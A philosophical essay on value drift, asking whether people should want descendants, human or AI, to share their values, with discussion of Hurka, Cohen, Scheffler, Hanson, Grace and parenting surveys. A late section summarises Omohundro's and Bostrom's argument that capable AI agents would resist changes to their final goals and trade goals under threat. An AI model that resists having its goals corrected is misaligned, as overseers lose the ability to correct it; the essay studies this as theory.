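Thomas Hurka's theory of virtue makes a stronger case for a shared outlook. Moore held that if something is good, loving it for itself is also good. *Virtue as Loving the Good* (Hurka 2009) discusses Sidgwick's arguments that virtue is neither the only good nor one good among several. If virtue means pursuing what is good, and virtue is the only good, the account risks being circular, because the virtuous person has nothing to pursue. Hurka's theory avoids this by starting with other goods, such as pleasure and knowledge, and adding attitudes toward them.

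Um (2023) states the main principles. If something is intrinsically good, then loving it for itself is also intrinsically good, and loving includes desiring it, pursuing it and taking pleasure in it. If something is intrinsically evil, hating it for itself is good. Virtue consists of these appropriate attitudes. A further principle, which Hurka calls comparative, is that an attitude always has less value than its object, whether the object is good or evil. So if your neighbor's pleasure is good, your being glad about it is a further but smaller good.

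On Hurka's view, the fixed-world test reveals a loss. The walkers in the valleys still take pleasure in beauty, but they no longer desire or pursue it for itself, and that desire and pursuit were also good. The builders' love of other things may make up for some of this. If they love knowledge and are glad of one another's happiness, they have plenty of virtue, but their devotion to economy of material adds none if economy is neither good nor bad in itself.

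The comparative principle limits how much the loss of an attitude can matter. If caring about beauty is a single attitude, the principle keeps its weight k below 1, which is the score for beautiful things. Beautiful valleys that nobody cares about therefore still rank above gray sheds full of people who long for beauty.

However, the limit applies to each attitude separately, and there may be many attitudes. If one person's love of beauty is worth 0.01, the love of two hundred such people is worth 2, and their sheds now rank above the uncared-for valleys. Attitudes can also pile up in layers. If A's admiration of a valley is good, then B's admiration of A's admiration is good, and so is C's admiration of B's. If each layer is worth half of what it is directed at, the layers add up to 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on, which approaches the value of the valley itself. Anyone who finds it absurd to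 prefer the sheds needs a rule for adding up attitudes as well as the comparative principle.

An anti-realist can also reject the first step, because caring about something doesn't entail caring whether other people care about it. One ordinary explanation of why we warm to people who love what we love is that they tend to help. In the fixed-world test, everything they would have done gets done anyway, so their help no longer matters and some of our warmth may disappear.

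I think some would remain if two hospitals gave identical care and their patients recovered equally well and had the same experiences.

In one hospital the nurses wish their patients well, and in another they feel nothing and work for the wages, though no patient can tell. Many people would think the first hospital better, which is some evidence for Hurka's view. But the difference between the hospitals is concern for particular patients, which the nurses in the first could have without any opinion on how much welfare matters in general.

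### Friendship and respect

Friendship works in much the same way. Moore thought affection consists in admiring another person's good qualities. Hurka (2014) finds this too restrictive in *Value and Friendship*, because a friend also desires good things for you that you don't yet have. On either account, friends have to care about each other, but they don't have to care about friendship itself.

Two clerks could share their society's sincere view that friendship is a pastime, less important than punctuality, and still lend each other money, sit up with each other through illnesses, and be happier about each other's promotions than about their own. Their relationship lacks nothing that someone who values friendship cares about. A society could also praise friendship constantly and contain very few friendships.

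Friendship could not exist if people regarded everyone else purely as tools. So a person who wants friendship in the year 3000 wants descendants to care about other people for those people's sake. This limits how far the outlook can change, but it still allows a vast number of outlooks.

A hedonist would object that friendship doesn't even require a real friend, because a perfect imitation could give you all the same experiences. Moore imagined a single person who enjoys, throughout eternity, the company of admirable people who do not exist. He thought this universe would be much worse than one in which the company was real. No argument compels a hedonist to agree, but most people do want real friends. If the hedonist were right, friendship would demand even less of descendants than it seems to.

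Respect is harder to separate from an outlook. To respect someone is, roughly, to treat their claims as limits on what you may do, even when that is inconvenient. A slave with a kind master may live comfortably, but the master does not respect him. People who keep every rule only because they fear fines do not respect each other either. So someone who wants the people of the year 3000 to respect one another wants them to think that other people's claims count, which is a good part of an outlook.

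Some people may want respect only for the secure protection it brings, which reliable fines might also provide. Those who want respect itself can still be flexible about what else their descendants believe. A society may respect its members because it regards them as children of God, or because everyone has agreed to live on equal terms, without believing that respect is valuable for its own sake.

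### Wanting to go on caring

Harry Frankfurt's account of caring seems to make every value partly about being held. In *The Reasons of Love* (2004), he distinguished caring about something from merely wanting it. A person can keep wanting something through inertia, and may be glad when the desire fades. A person who cares about something also wants the desire to last, and is disposed to sustain it if it weakens. On this account, the founder whose wish for her chess club applied only while she still had that wish never fully cared about chess.

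If Frankfurt is right, a lover of beauty wants to go on loving beauty. But this desire concerns only the lover's own caring, and the lover will be dead long before the year 3000. Wanting somebody else to care about beauty after one's death is a further desire, which Frankfurt's account of caring doesn't supply.

Even within a single life, people often want to keep caring about a goal because they are less likely to achieve it if they stop. A woman who has spent her career fighting polio wants to stay committed because the work isn't finished. She may look forward to the day when nobody has to think about polio. Frankfurt could answer that she would still want to care if the disease came back. No doubt she would, but mainly because caring would help to get rid of it again.

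A mother who wants to go on loving her son would dread a pill that ended her love, even if she knew he would be just as healthy and never find out. But her love is part of their relationship, so the pill would end something they both value. The fixed-world test therefore excludes this case, because the test holds every such relationship fixed.

### Keeping particular things

G. A. Cohen's *Rescuing Conservatism* (2011) describes a kind of attachment that people could also have to an outlook. Cohen argued that people who value a thing want to keep that particular thing, even if destroying it would make room for something slightly better, because they care about the thing itself and not just how much value it has. His main example was his Oxford college, All Souls, whose character he wanted to preserve. He also would have hated to lose his old eraser, even in exchange for one just as worn.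 He put the eraser in a separate category because he valued it for its connection with him, whereas anyone could value the college as the particular valuable thing it is.

The college and every painting still exist in the fixed world, but a person can also value an outlook as Cohen valued his college. Someone might love the Quaker habit of waiting in silence for agreement, and the belief in an inner light that goes with it. If descendants replaced that outlook with an equally admirable one, this person would have lost something, even if every friendship and pleasure stayed the same. The quality of the replacement would not make up for the loss, because part of what this person values is that the outlook is shared.

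Cohen can accept the objection that every cherished thing replaced something else. If people in 1437 had kept everything they valued, there might have been no room for All Souls, which dates from 1438. Cohen's bias is in favor of whatever valuable things exist, so people in 1437 had reasons to keep what they valued, just as he had reasons to keep All Souls. He didn't claim that these reasons outweigh all others, and he didn't extend his conservatism to injustice. An anti-realist can give the same reply, since it doesn't depend on a standpoint outside anybody's attachments.

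The attachment requires little, however. A language needs only a community of speakers to survive, even if the rest of the world speaks something else. Similarly, if you love a particular outlook, a few thousand people who hold it in the year 3000 would be enough to preserve it. Cohen's argument therefore gives a reason to regret the extinction of an outlook, but much less reason to regret that most descendants don't share it.

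### Traditions and unfinished work

In *The Normativity of Tradition* (2010), Samuel Scheffler argued that belonging to a tradition gives people reasons to carry it on, because they see themselves as looking after something handed down to them. He went further in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), arguing that much of what we do now would lose its point for us if we thought nobody would come after us.

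In one of Scheffler's cases, everyone has become infertile. Nobody dies early, but no more children will be born. In *Future Generations*, an episode of Agnes Callard and Robin Hanson's podcast *Minds Almost Meeting*, Callard, a philosopher, says the thought of this horrifies her more than the thought of her own death. As she explains it, Scheffler thinks our lives would collapse if we believed we were the last generation, because most of what we find meaningful would stop seeming so.

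The infertility case is poor evidence about shared values because it removes future people, their achievements and their outlook all at once. To find out which of these losses we mind, we have to consider each one separately. A cancer researcher whose work will take a century needs successors to finish it, even if they do it for the money, and a composer needs people who will enjoy the music, but neither needs descendants who agree with them about what matters.

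A family that has kept Passover for generations may want its descendants to share its outlook as well as continue the practice. Suppose that people in the year 3000 still gather each spring, say all the words and sing the songs, but do it because reciting is good for the memory. They are fond of one another, and the evening is as warm as ever. Many families would say that the tradition had ended and a re-enactment had replaced it. Taking part in this tradition includes believing, or at least caring, that the story is one's own, so the tradition can't stay the same if that outlook changes.

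Even so, the outlook does not have to stay fixed. Scheffler himself has argued that cultures survive by changing. People who keep Passover today differ greatly from one another, and from their ancestors, in what they believe about God. A tradition requires enough continuity for later members to see themselves as carrying on the same thing, but people outside the tradition don't have to see themselves this way.

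Hanson's own reactions suggest how much of the horror is about emptiness. If humans died out, he says, it would reassure him that there were aliens elsewhere who found their lives valuable. He feels some allegiance to humanity over the aliens, though he isn't sure how strong it is. He compares a civilization of a billion people that lasts ten generations with one of a million people that lasts 10,000 generations. Each contains ten billion lives, but he reports that people clearly prefer the longer one, and he takes this to show that they value connection across time. Callard suspects they are simply picturing themselves far from the end.

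Her main objection to Scheffler is that he makes humanity look like a pyramid scheme. There will eventually be a last generation. If each generation's life has meaning only because of the next, then the last generation's life has none, so neither does the life of the one before, and so on back to us. This argument works if *all* the meaning comes from successors. Suppose instead that each generation's life has a meaning of 1 in itself, plus nine tenths of the meaning of the next. The last generation then has 1, the one before it has 1.9, the one before that has 2.71, and generations far from the end have nearly 10. Being last would be very sad, as Hanson thinks, but not meaningless. In this sum, each generation's life gains meaning because the next one's life is worth something, though it may be worth something for quite different reasons.

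### What parents want for their children

To illustrate the wish for heirs who share one's values, Hanson describes a grocer whose family has run the same shop for ten generations, but whose children want to go into software. He says some parents in history would have disowned their children for this. He thinks most people would draw the line somewhere, for example if their children became committed Nazis.

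In September and October 2022, Pew Research Center (2023) surveyed 3,757 American parents of children under 18, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. It asked how important it was to them that their children have each of several qualities as adults. Two of these were having religious beliefs and having political beliefs "that are similar to your own". A separate question asked how important it was that their children do certain things as adults, such as having "jobs or careers they enjoy". These are some of the answers, in percentages.

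| Hope for the child as an adult | Extremely important | Very | Somewhat | Not too | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be honest and ethical | 66 | 28 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Have a job or career they enjoy | 47 | 41 | 10 | 1 | under 0.5 |
| Help others in need | 40 | 41 | 16 | 2 | 1 |
| Accept people who are different | 42 | 38 | 15 | 4 | 2 |
| Have similar religious beliefs | 17 | 18 | 22 | 21 | 22 |
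| Have similar political beliefs | 4 | 12 | 29 | 31 | 24 |

In *Parenting in America Today*, Minkin and Horowitz (2023) report that 94% of parents rated honesty as extremely or very important, compared with 35% for shared religion and 16% for shared politics. For shared religion, the figure was 70% among white evangelical Protestant parents but only 8% among parents with no religious affiliation.

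Pew did not ask about happiness, and an enjoyable career is only a rough substitute for it. The closest figure comes from an old survey by LifeWay Research, an evangelical research organization, which asked 1,200 parents what successful parenting means. 25% mentioned children who are happy as adults, and 9% mentioned being godly or having faith in God, according to Baptist Standard's *In gauging successful parenting, few consider faith*.

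Parents who want a child to be honest and ethical want the child to hold a value, and almost certainly one that they hold too. Pew's figures seem to show that most parents care more about what their children are like and how their lives go than about agreement, but Pew used the words "similar to your own" only in the items on religion and politics. The figures therefore show that parents are relaxed about some disagreements, but give no reason to think they would be relaxed about a child who saw nothing wrong with lying.

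The wish to share a belief also seems to depend on how much the belief matters to the parent. In another survey, of parents with children aged 13 to 17, Pew Research Center's *U.S. Teens Take After Their Parents Religiously* found that 55% of religiously affiliated parents thought it very important to raise their teenager in their religion, while 90% thought it very important that the teenager work hard. The share who thought a religious upbringing very important was 83% among affiliated parents who called religion very important in their own lives and 21% among other affiliated parents. So the low averages partly reflect how many parents don't consider religion very important in their own lives.

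Some parents may also feel no need to insist on agreement because their children will probably agree with them anyway. According to Pew Research Center's *Most U.S. parents pass along their religion and politics to their children*, 81% of Republican parents and 89% of Democratic parents in a 2019 survey had teenagers with the same leaning. Among parents with no religion, who seldom call agreement important, 86% had teenagers who also had no religion.

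In September 2025, Ipsos (2025) asked 1,305 American adults which of two statements was closer to their view. Fifty-six percent chose "Family is for life, regardless of what they believe or do", and 44% chose "It's OK to disown relatives for what they believe or do". The online poll did not use a random sample, and its wording combined beliefs and deeds, so someone who picked the second statement could have been thinking of a brother's opinions or of his crimes.

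None of these questions distinguishes wanting agreement for its own sake from wanting it as a means. One mother told Pew Research Center, "I want my children to share the same faith". She may believe that faith will save their souls, keep them out of trouble, or give the family something to do together on Sundays. She may also just want them to believe what she believes. The same is true of honesty, which a parent can value in a child because liars lose their friends.

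A survey closer to the fixed-world test would describe two possible grandchildren who are equally honest, kind and contented, with the same friends and pleasures, but only one of whom shares the parent's religion. It would then ask the parent how much better it would be to have that one. Even then, the answers would concern family, and a grandmother can badly want her family to share her faith without minding what strangers believe in the year 3000.

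## How broadly the object of a value is described

Someone who wants people in the year 3000 to have music might want them to have the songs she grew up with, or she might be happy with anything that does for them what those songs do for her. If singing dies out and another art takes its place, she gets what she wanted only in the second case.

Robin Hanson put this problem to the AI researcher Katja Grace in a recorded conversation. Frank Lantz paraphrases the exchange in *Tales from the Drift Wars* and warns readers that the wording is his own. In his version, Hanson starts with a particular song. You might accept that the song will disappear as long as people still like hip hop, and that hip hop will disappear as long as they still like music. You might even give up music if people enjoyed something else that was complex and difficult and left room for skill and expression. It bothers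 Hanson that there is no principle for deciding where to stop. Grace answers that you have a reason to preserve whatever you do value.

Grace is right that nobody needs a principle to justify stopping at music, just as nobody needs one to justify loving music. But her answer assumes there is a fact about which level a person values, and Hanson doubts that there always is.

Each broader description lets in more futures. Let S₁ be the set of futures that contain the song, S₂ those that contain hip hop, S₃ those that contain music, and S₄ those that contain music or something like it. Then

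S₁ ⊂ S₂ ⊂ S₃ ⊂ S₄,

so broadening the description can turn a loss into no loss, but never the reverse. If you go far enough up, to "people do things they find worthwhile", the description fits almost any future, including one full of contented dog-kickers. Drift is then harmless only because hardly anything would count as harm. If you go far enough down, every change is a loss. Hanson makes a complaint of this second kind when he says that the case against AI successors would condemn any changed descendants at all.

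David Hume's *A Dialogue* shows how easy it is to describe values more broadly. A traveller named Palamedes describes a country called Fourli, whose morals are the opposite of ours, and then reveals that he has been talking about the much-admired ancients. The narrator replies that different moral codes can rest on the same principles, just as the Rhine flows north and the Rhone south though both rise in the same mountains and obey the same gravity. Hume thought that people everywhere praise qualities that are useful or agreeable, which rules some things out. But a description of our values that fits every moral code also fits the codes we would hate our descendants to adopt.

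### Caring at several levels at once

Most people care about things at several levels of generality, though Hanson's question about where to stop suggests that a value has its object at only one. Suppose our music lover gives a future 1 point for containing her favorite song, 4 for containing hip hop, 25 for containing music, and 20 for containing music or a comparable art. A future with the song scores 50, one with hip hop but not the song scores 49, one with music but no hip hop scores 45, and one with a comparable art but no music scores 20.

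This scoring lets her regret the song without thinking its loss a catastrophe, and find some comfort in the new art without thinking it makes up for music, so neither half of the dilemma applies to her. Hanson could reply that she now needs four unprincipled numbers instead of one unprincipled stopping point. She does, but rough numbers are enough for many purposes. For example, almost any weights she would recognize as hers make the end of all music worse than the end of one song.

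The hard cases are those where the ranking changes with the weights. We can examine them by looking at people in the past, who also had values, because we know what became of the objects of those values.

### A visitor from antiquity

Hanson and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz disagreed about how an ancient visitor would judge the modern world. In Lantz's paraphrase, Mowshowitz thinks an average ancient Greek or Egyptian would get over the shock and see a great deal of good in it, such as longer lives, less disease and nicer houses. He expects the visitor would, on reflection, endorse most of our values too, including our rejection of slavery.

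Hanson is right to separate increases in power from changes in values. An ancient Greek who admires our hospitals shows only that he still values health. Hanson then lists changes that ancient people might well have minded. We don't worship their gods or honor their family lines, we talk back to our elders, and we put romance ahead of devotion to family. Mowshowitz answers that much ancient religion was a bargain. People worshipped Apollo for practical reasons, and a visitor who learned that those reasons no longer applied would be fine with giving up the worship.

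Imagine an ancient farmer near Delphi who brings Apollo a goat every year. How he should judge today's world depends on what he wants from the offering.

| What the farmer wants | Does the modern world have it? |
|---|---|
| Protection from plague and famine | Yes, far more than he ever had |
| Apollo honored with sacrifices | Almost nowhere |
| People revering something greater than themselves | Yes, in churches, mosques and temples, and perhaps in observatories |

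The first row gives Mowshowitz's reading, in which the sacrifice is a means. The other two rows describe things the farmer might want for their own sake, one narrowly and one broadly. Nearly everything he cared about has gone if the narrow description is right, but billions of people provide what he wanted every week if the broad one is.

His beliefs complicate the comparison. If he wants Apollo honored because he thinks Apollo is real and deserves it, he may stop wanting this once he learns that Apollo doesn't exist. In that case, the absence of worship today would not be a loss by his standards, because he was mistaken about there being a god to honor. But he would only have corrected a factual mistake, which doesn't support the broad description. A farmer who loved the festival for itself could stop believing in the god and still be sorry that nobody holds the festival anymore.

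### Separating ends from means

We can rule out some descriptions of what someone values by asking whether they want the thing described only as a means to something else. Grace applies this test to broccoli. She enjoys broccoli, and she likes eating food she enjoys. She would not mind if her tastes moved to another vegetable, but she would not want to stop enjoying food altogether.

Hanson objects that people seldom know which of their goals are fundamental. They can't tell, for example, whether they want profits in order to be liked or want to be liked in order to make profits. *Disentangling our terminal and instrumental values*, a reply to one of Hanson's essays, goes further and argues that people habitually overstate how many of their goals are ends. It uses sex as a difficult example. Evolution favored sex as a way to spread genes but gave people drives that often make them want it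 for its own sake, and whether it is an end seems to vary with circumstances.

However, the reason a desire evolved is not our reason for having it. Honor, for example, was useful where there were no police, because a reputation for hitting back kept thieves away. But a man who fought duels had come to value honor for itself, so he would not have accepted courts as a substitute, even if they now do that job better. Hanson makes a similar point against Mowshowitz when he says that many ancient attitudes to marriage, war and death were not practical in the minds of the people who held them.

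So Mowshowitz is right about any worshippers for whom sacrifice really was a bargain, but wrong about the rest. For those others, the test also doesn't settle how broadly to describe what they value, because the farmer can want both Apollo's honor and reverence in general for their own sake.

### What people would miss

Another approach is to offer people a substitute and see whether they take it. In a story from book 3 of Herodotus's *Histories*, the Persian king Darius asked some Greeks what he would have to pay them to eat the bodies of their dead fathers, and they said no sum would do. He then asked the Callatians, an Indian people who ate their dead fathers, what they would take to burn them. They cried out and begged him not to say such things.

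If both peoples are described as honoring their dead fathers, they agree completely. Yet neither would accept the other's rite, which suggests that each valued something narrower. But Darius was asking the Greeks to give up both cremating their fathers and honoring them, since Greeks regarded eating the dead as desecration. To separate the two, one would have to ask whether a Greek would mind if his remote descendants ate their fathers with complete reverence, in a country where everyone understood the act as an honor. Herodotus doesn't tell us, and Greeks might well have disagreed about it.

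The Roman senator Symmachus came close to answering the same question about worship. In 384 he petitioned the emperor Valentinian II to return the altar of the goddess Victory to the Senate house, after an earlier Christian emperor had removed it. He argued that everybody looks up at the same stars, and that no single road could lead to so great a mystery. This describes reverence very broadly. But Christian Rome already had plenty of reverence, so he would have had little reason to write if he hadn't also wanted the altar back. If the altar was worth 3 to him and reverence in general 7, a devoutly Christian Rome without the altar scored 7 out of 10 by his values.

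What people would miss is therefore better evidence than what they say in the abstract, but it is still imperfect. People miss what they are used to, and an emigrant who misses the bread from home may not care whether such bread exists in a thousand years. People also overlook things they have never had to do without. Few would list darkness at night among the things they value, but some realize they value it when a neighbor installs a floodlight.

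### What reflection would change

Mowshowitz's claim concerned what the visitor would endorse *on reflection*. Reflection often leads people to describe what they value more broadly, because they notice that they like many particular things for one reason and start to care about that reason. *Value systematization* compares this to replacing a set of beliefs with simpler ones that generalize better. The farmer might notice that he feels the same awe at Apollo's temple, at his mother's grave and during thunderstorms, and conclude that the awe mattered most.

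But he doesn't have to. In Minds Almost Meeting's *Can We Change Values?*, Hanson discusses criticizing one's own values for inconsistency, and observes that a person can block the criticism by denying that their values have any structure. Such a person can want the blue pen today and the red one tomorrow. Agnes Callard replies that the criticism depends on whether you value consistency. Likewise, a farmer who doesn't care about having simple values can admit that all three things fill him with awe and still care about Apollo in particular.

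Habit can also be mistaken for reflection. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, again in Lantz's paraphrase, suggests that Plato might be disoriented in our world at first but would find it ordinary after a decade. No doubt he would, but a decade in Sparta might have made Sparta seem ordinary too. Hanson thinks that argument seldom changes values and that people mostly go along with the world around them. If so, a visitor's approval of us after ten years here is weak evidence about what he valued when he came. His approval would be stronger evidence if he learned everything about us, went home to Delphi, and still approved ten years later.

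In *AI fear is mostly fear of future*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson writes that if people in the past had really understood the changes that were coming, most would probably have voted against most of them. He bases this on four decades among futurists and gives no data on past people. If he is right, they might have objected because they saw that the future lacked what they valued, or because the description of it seemed strange to them, even though that future had most of what they valued.

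### Gain and degeneration together

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong has argued that people of the past could rightly judge that we have improved in some ways and declined in others. He thinks the clearest improvements are in how we treat people who used to be treated badly. He claims that almost everyone in history would have agreed that it would be better for someone not to be a slave if freedom benefited that person more and society lost nothing, and that most defenses of slavery must therefore have depended on mistakes about what was good for slaves or on benefits to other people.

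Other changes have no such direction. A visitor from the past might ask why we don't see our second cousins every two weeks, and why we gossip about celebrities rather than neighbors. He might grant that our courts are fairer than his feuds and still despise us for letting officials defend our honor. Armstrong adds that cultures balance virtues such as honesty and tact differently, and that nothing suggests the balance is improving. He expects both trends to continue, with our descendants treating more people well while moving away from our values in other respects.

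Armstrong counts it as degeneration when other people's values move away from one's own. For anyone whose values concern only their objects, that change alone is not degeneration. Armstrong's example still counts as degeneration for such a person, because the visitor wanted families to spend time together and they spend less. He loses some of what he valued, as well as people who agreed with him about it.

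Armstrong's claim about slavery is shakier. A slaveholder could accept the hypothetical question and reply that society always loses something when a slave is freed, since the master loses a worker. Some defenders of slavery also seem to have valued the racial hierarchy itself, not just the labor. According to an Anglican hymn of 1848, God put the rich man in his castle and the poor man at his gate. People who valued rank in this way lost something by their own standards when it weakened. We needn't be sorry for them, since we are judging by our own values, but the changes Armstrong calls improvements were not improvements by everyone's standards.

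The more broadly a value's object is described, the easier it is to say that descendants have realized it. If dinners with second cousins were only a way to have company and help in hard times, then nothing has been lost, because friends and insurance now provide both. Such descriptions are suspiciously convenient for the winners. Hanson observes in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 235* that changes in values usually end a fight between factions, and that the winners then tell stories about why everyone should be glad. A good way to tell such a story is to redescribe what the losers wanted so that they seem to have it. To guard against this, one can ask whether the losers would have accepted the description before they lost.

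### Where present values run out

Even someone who honestly passes all these tests may find that they don't settle every case. In *Which Of Your Origins Are You?*, Hanson explains that people absorb values from their culture and mix in their own temperament and experience. The resulting values are detailed enough for the choices people typically face, but vague about most possible choices. He thinks people given one of those choices at random would hardly know what to do and would react to its surface features.

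Every record our music lover has bought is consistent with her valuing hip hop, music, or difficult and expressive arts in general. These theories differ only in what they imply about worlds without hip hop or without music, and she has never had to choose between such worlds. *How to find the right abstraction level of human values*, a set of working notes, describes the two ways to go wrong when inferring values from behavior. One could infer something too narrow, such as that a person wants to raise their left arm by two centimeters on a certain day in a certain place, or something too broad, such as that people care only about money. The narrow theory fits everything the person did, but only by treating every slip as something they wanted.

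Hanson considers other evidence, such as intuitions about imagined cases, the choices of one's friends, and theories about how one's values arose. He finds no principle in it for an intermediate position, so he is tempted by an extreme. He could embrace every accident that shaped him, or he could see himself as trying to win at natural selection and count everything else about himself as error. He finds the first hard to accept and leans toward the second.

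One of his commenters tests the second extreme with two futures. In one, your descendants are small, unintelligent rodents, and friendly aliens carry them all over the galaxy. In the other, your descendants are intelligent people, but there are far fewer of them and the aliens confine them to Earth. The rodents are more successful by the standard of natural selection, but most of us would much rather have the people. Lacking a principle for where to draw the line is also a poor reason to go to an extreme. Nobody can say exactly where a mountain ends, but that doesn't make it a single rock or the whole county.

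We can also judge some very remote futures clearly. Grace imagines a world in which nothing happens except that a number in a ledger grows. She is sure that this world leaves out whatever she cares about, even though she isn't sure what that is. She can be sure because the world fits none of the descriptions she might give of what she values. Hanson himself admits that vast uniformity stretching to the horizon would be pretty disappointing.

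A description of what a person values is *admissible* if it fits everything she has chosen and felt, and she would accept it on reflection. If a future contains the valued object under every admissible description, she has lost nothing through value drift. If it contains the object under none of them, she has lost it. If it contains the object under some but not others, her values do not determine whether she has lost it.

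This is different from a tie. Suppose one future has music much like ours, and another has no music but a magnificent art of composing scents. Two admissible scorings for our music lover might look like this, with invented numbers.

| | Music future | Scent future | Ledger future |
|---|---|---|---|
| She cares about music in particular | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| She cares about difficult, expressive arts | 10 | 12 | 0 |

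The ledger comes last on both scorings, but the scorings disagree about the other two futures. If those two were exactly tied, any small improvement to the music future would put it ahead. Yet on the second scoring, adding a concert hall worth 1 point raises the music future only to 11, still below the other future's 12.

If she doesn't know which scoring is hers, she can treat the question like any other uncertainty. At even odds, the scent future has an expected score of 8, so the music future scores higher. But if nothing about her makes one scoring the right one, there are no odds to work out. Another commenter told Hanson that without mind-independent moral facts, there may be no truth to discover and we may simply have to choose.

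She might choose the broader scoring because it is easier to satisfy. *Disentangling our terminal and instrumental values* recommends a mild version of this. Its author means to nudge any preferences about descendants that are open to change toward Hanson's, which are easier to satisfy. This is reasonable when she is choosing between admissible descriptions, because she gives up nothing she definitely wanted. Outside that range, she would be giving up something she wanted because it was hard to satisfy, like ending a shortage of chess partners by getting people to lose interest in chess.

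A reader of *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk*, Grace's post about one of their conversations, sees two ways to respond to this. One is that people have little in particular to object to about some drift, because their knowledge of their own values doesn't extend to sufficiently unfamiliar circumstances. The other is that further thought might one day allow a detailed judgement about which directions are desirable, and the reader thinks this is worth waiting for before allowing much drift. Waiting would help our music lover if her values already contain an answer about the scents that she hasn't worked out. If they don't, more thought could only lead her to adopt an answer, and someone just like her might adopt the other.

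## Whether people who aim at other things would still realize the object

Even if you only want beautiful things to exist in the year 3000, you have a reason to hope that people will care about beauty then, because people who care about it try to make beautiful things and not wreck the ones they have.

To see how strong this reason is, let p be the probability that beautiful things exist in the year 3000 if people then care about beauty, and q the probability if they don't. If the existence of beautiful things is worth v to you, their sharing your love of beauty is worth (p − q)v as a means. With p at 0.9, q at 0.2 and v at 10, it is worth 7. If q is 0.85, because thrifty builders would probably produce lovely valleys anyway, it is worth only 0.5. The result depends heavily on q, which people who worry about drift usually assume is low.

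### Keeping a goal as a means

The computer scientist Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, argues that almost any sufficiently capable AI system would try to keep its goals, whatever they were. He imagines an agent that loves books. If a mutation or an arsonist's suggestion gave it the goal of burning books, it would not just stop collecting them but start destroying them. An agent that can foresee this has a reason to prevent it. It also has a reason to resist milder changes. According to *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a chess robot would resist being made to care about checkers as well, since it would then play less chess.

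An agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them in the future. Bostrom (2012) calls this goal-content integrity in *The Superintelligent Will*. The argument covers only final goals, which the agent wants for their own sake. A sensible agent changes its other goals whenever it finds a better way to achieve its final ones.

Bostrom's agent keeps its goal to help bring about the result, like the woman who wants to stay committed to fighting polio. The same reasoning applies to an agent's descendants as well as its later self, since both can finish its work or undo it.

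Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, denies that real AI systems would converge on such means. He argues that success in the real world depends on too many interacting variables for anyone to compute a complete measure of it, so arguments about perfect maximizers don't apply. That may be a good reason to doubt some predictions about AI. But a person can see that arsonists are bad for libraries without such a measure, which is enough reason to want book lovers to inherit the library.

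Bostrom also lists situations in which an agent might change its final goals on purpose. Others may be able to read its goals, and may refuse to deal with it unless it values keeping its word as an end in itself. Others may also have preferences about what it values. Storing part of a goal may take more resources than that part's likely usefulness justifies. Or the agent may want to have different goals, like someone who wants to be moved by compassion.

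Omohundro credits a related case to Carl Shulman. An agent can deter its enemies by coming to value revenge, even when revenge harms the agent itself, and letting them see this. Suppose that a village wants only peace, but raises its children to value avenging any raid, however much harm that does to the village. The neighbors know this and stay away. The village may then have more peace than if it had raised pacifists. If so, the founders get what they wanted because their grandchildren don't share their values.

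In other cases, agents take on new goals out of need or under threat. *Rational agents have universal drives* suggests that a very poor system might accept payment for adopting a marketer's goals, and that a defeated one would rather have its goals altered, keeping some of them, than be destroyed. A conquered people makes a similar bargain when it raises its children in the victors' religion so that they can keep their language.

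So the argument for preserving a value allows that other aims sometimes serve its object as well or better. But in the village, the founders arranged for this to happen. It is harder to predict what descendants will do when nobody has arranged it.

### The coincidence argument

Suppose only one in a thousand of the futures open to our descendants contains what you value, and their aims have no connection with it. Then they have a one in a thousand chance of producing it. Forethought compares this to sailing to a small, distant island with a crew that doesn't care about getting there. The crew would be very unlikely to reach the island unless something else steered them to it.

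This argument fails when most futures would contain the object anyway. Whether a narrower target is realized depends on whether something steers the future toward it, and Forethought describes several ways this can happen.

The sailors may care about their wages, which they get only if they do their jobs. The ship then reaches the island although nobody on board wanted to go there, but somebody on shore presumably did and paid for the voyage. Similarly, if a few rich patrons in the year 3000 love beauty, they could pay indifferent builders to fill the valleys with it, but the patrons would still hold the value.

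Flight evolved in animals more than once without anyone aiming for it, because animals that could fly left more offspring. But selection maintains flight only while it provides that advantage. The dodo's ancestors flew to Mauritius, where there were few predators, and their descendants lost the ability to fly.

Trade has made humanity much richer than it was a few centuries ago, although very few people have tried to enrich the whole world. Adam Smith's butcher and baker supply our dinner out of self-interest, which works because both sides of a trade can gain. Forethought doubts that the example generalizes. People want wealth for themselves, but some valuable things, such as wild nature, may not be good *for* anyone, in which case nobody has a selfish reason to supply them.

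In all these cases, the object appears to the extent that it goes along with whatever is rewarded. An estimate of q therefore depends on what will earn rewards in the year 3000 and how closely beauty or knowledge will track it. A link that holds today may not last once people try hard to maximize what is rewarded. Heylighen discusses a familiar version of this, Goodhart's law, by which a measure becomes less reliable once people make it their target. Publication counts were a tolerable guide to a scientist's work until scientists began writing to raise them. Thrift might likewise go along with grace in a bridge until engineers can remove every unnecessary gram.

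Even when the object appears as a by-product, there may not be much of it. The AI researcher Paul Christiano made this point in the comments on his 2018 essay about which AIs would make good successors. He thought that if an AI wanted certain things to exist, and those things happened to be conscious and have valuable experiences, we probably still wouldn't get a morally significant amount of valuable experience, because nobody would be optimizing for it.

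Farming gives some idea of how large the difference can be. A square mile of wild land supports perhaps one forager, but it can often feed hundreds of people once somebody grows crops on it. The difference matters only if you want as much of the object as possible. If a few thousand lovely valleys would satisfy you, you may not need anyone to optimize for beauty, and you have little reason to worry about Christiano's remark.

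### Knowledge that pays

In Lantz's paraphrase of a conversation between Hanson and Grace, Hanson says that many of our values have a function, so we should expect them to last. He contrasts them with "spandrels", which are not direct products of adaptation, and wonders whether those are the values people fear losing. One can also ask whether the objects of values have a function. If our descendants compete with each other, will having knowledge, beauty or welfare help them survive and multiply?

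Of the things we value, knowledge seems the most likely to be produced by people who aim at something else, since it is useful for almost any aim. Forethought lists knowledge, feats of engineering, and the spread of life and complex systems among the things people would probably produce whatever their goals. But people who want knowledge only as a means will seek only what serves their other goals.

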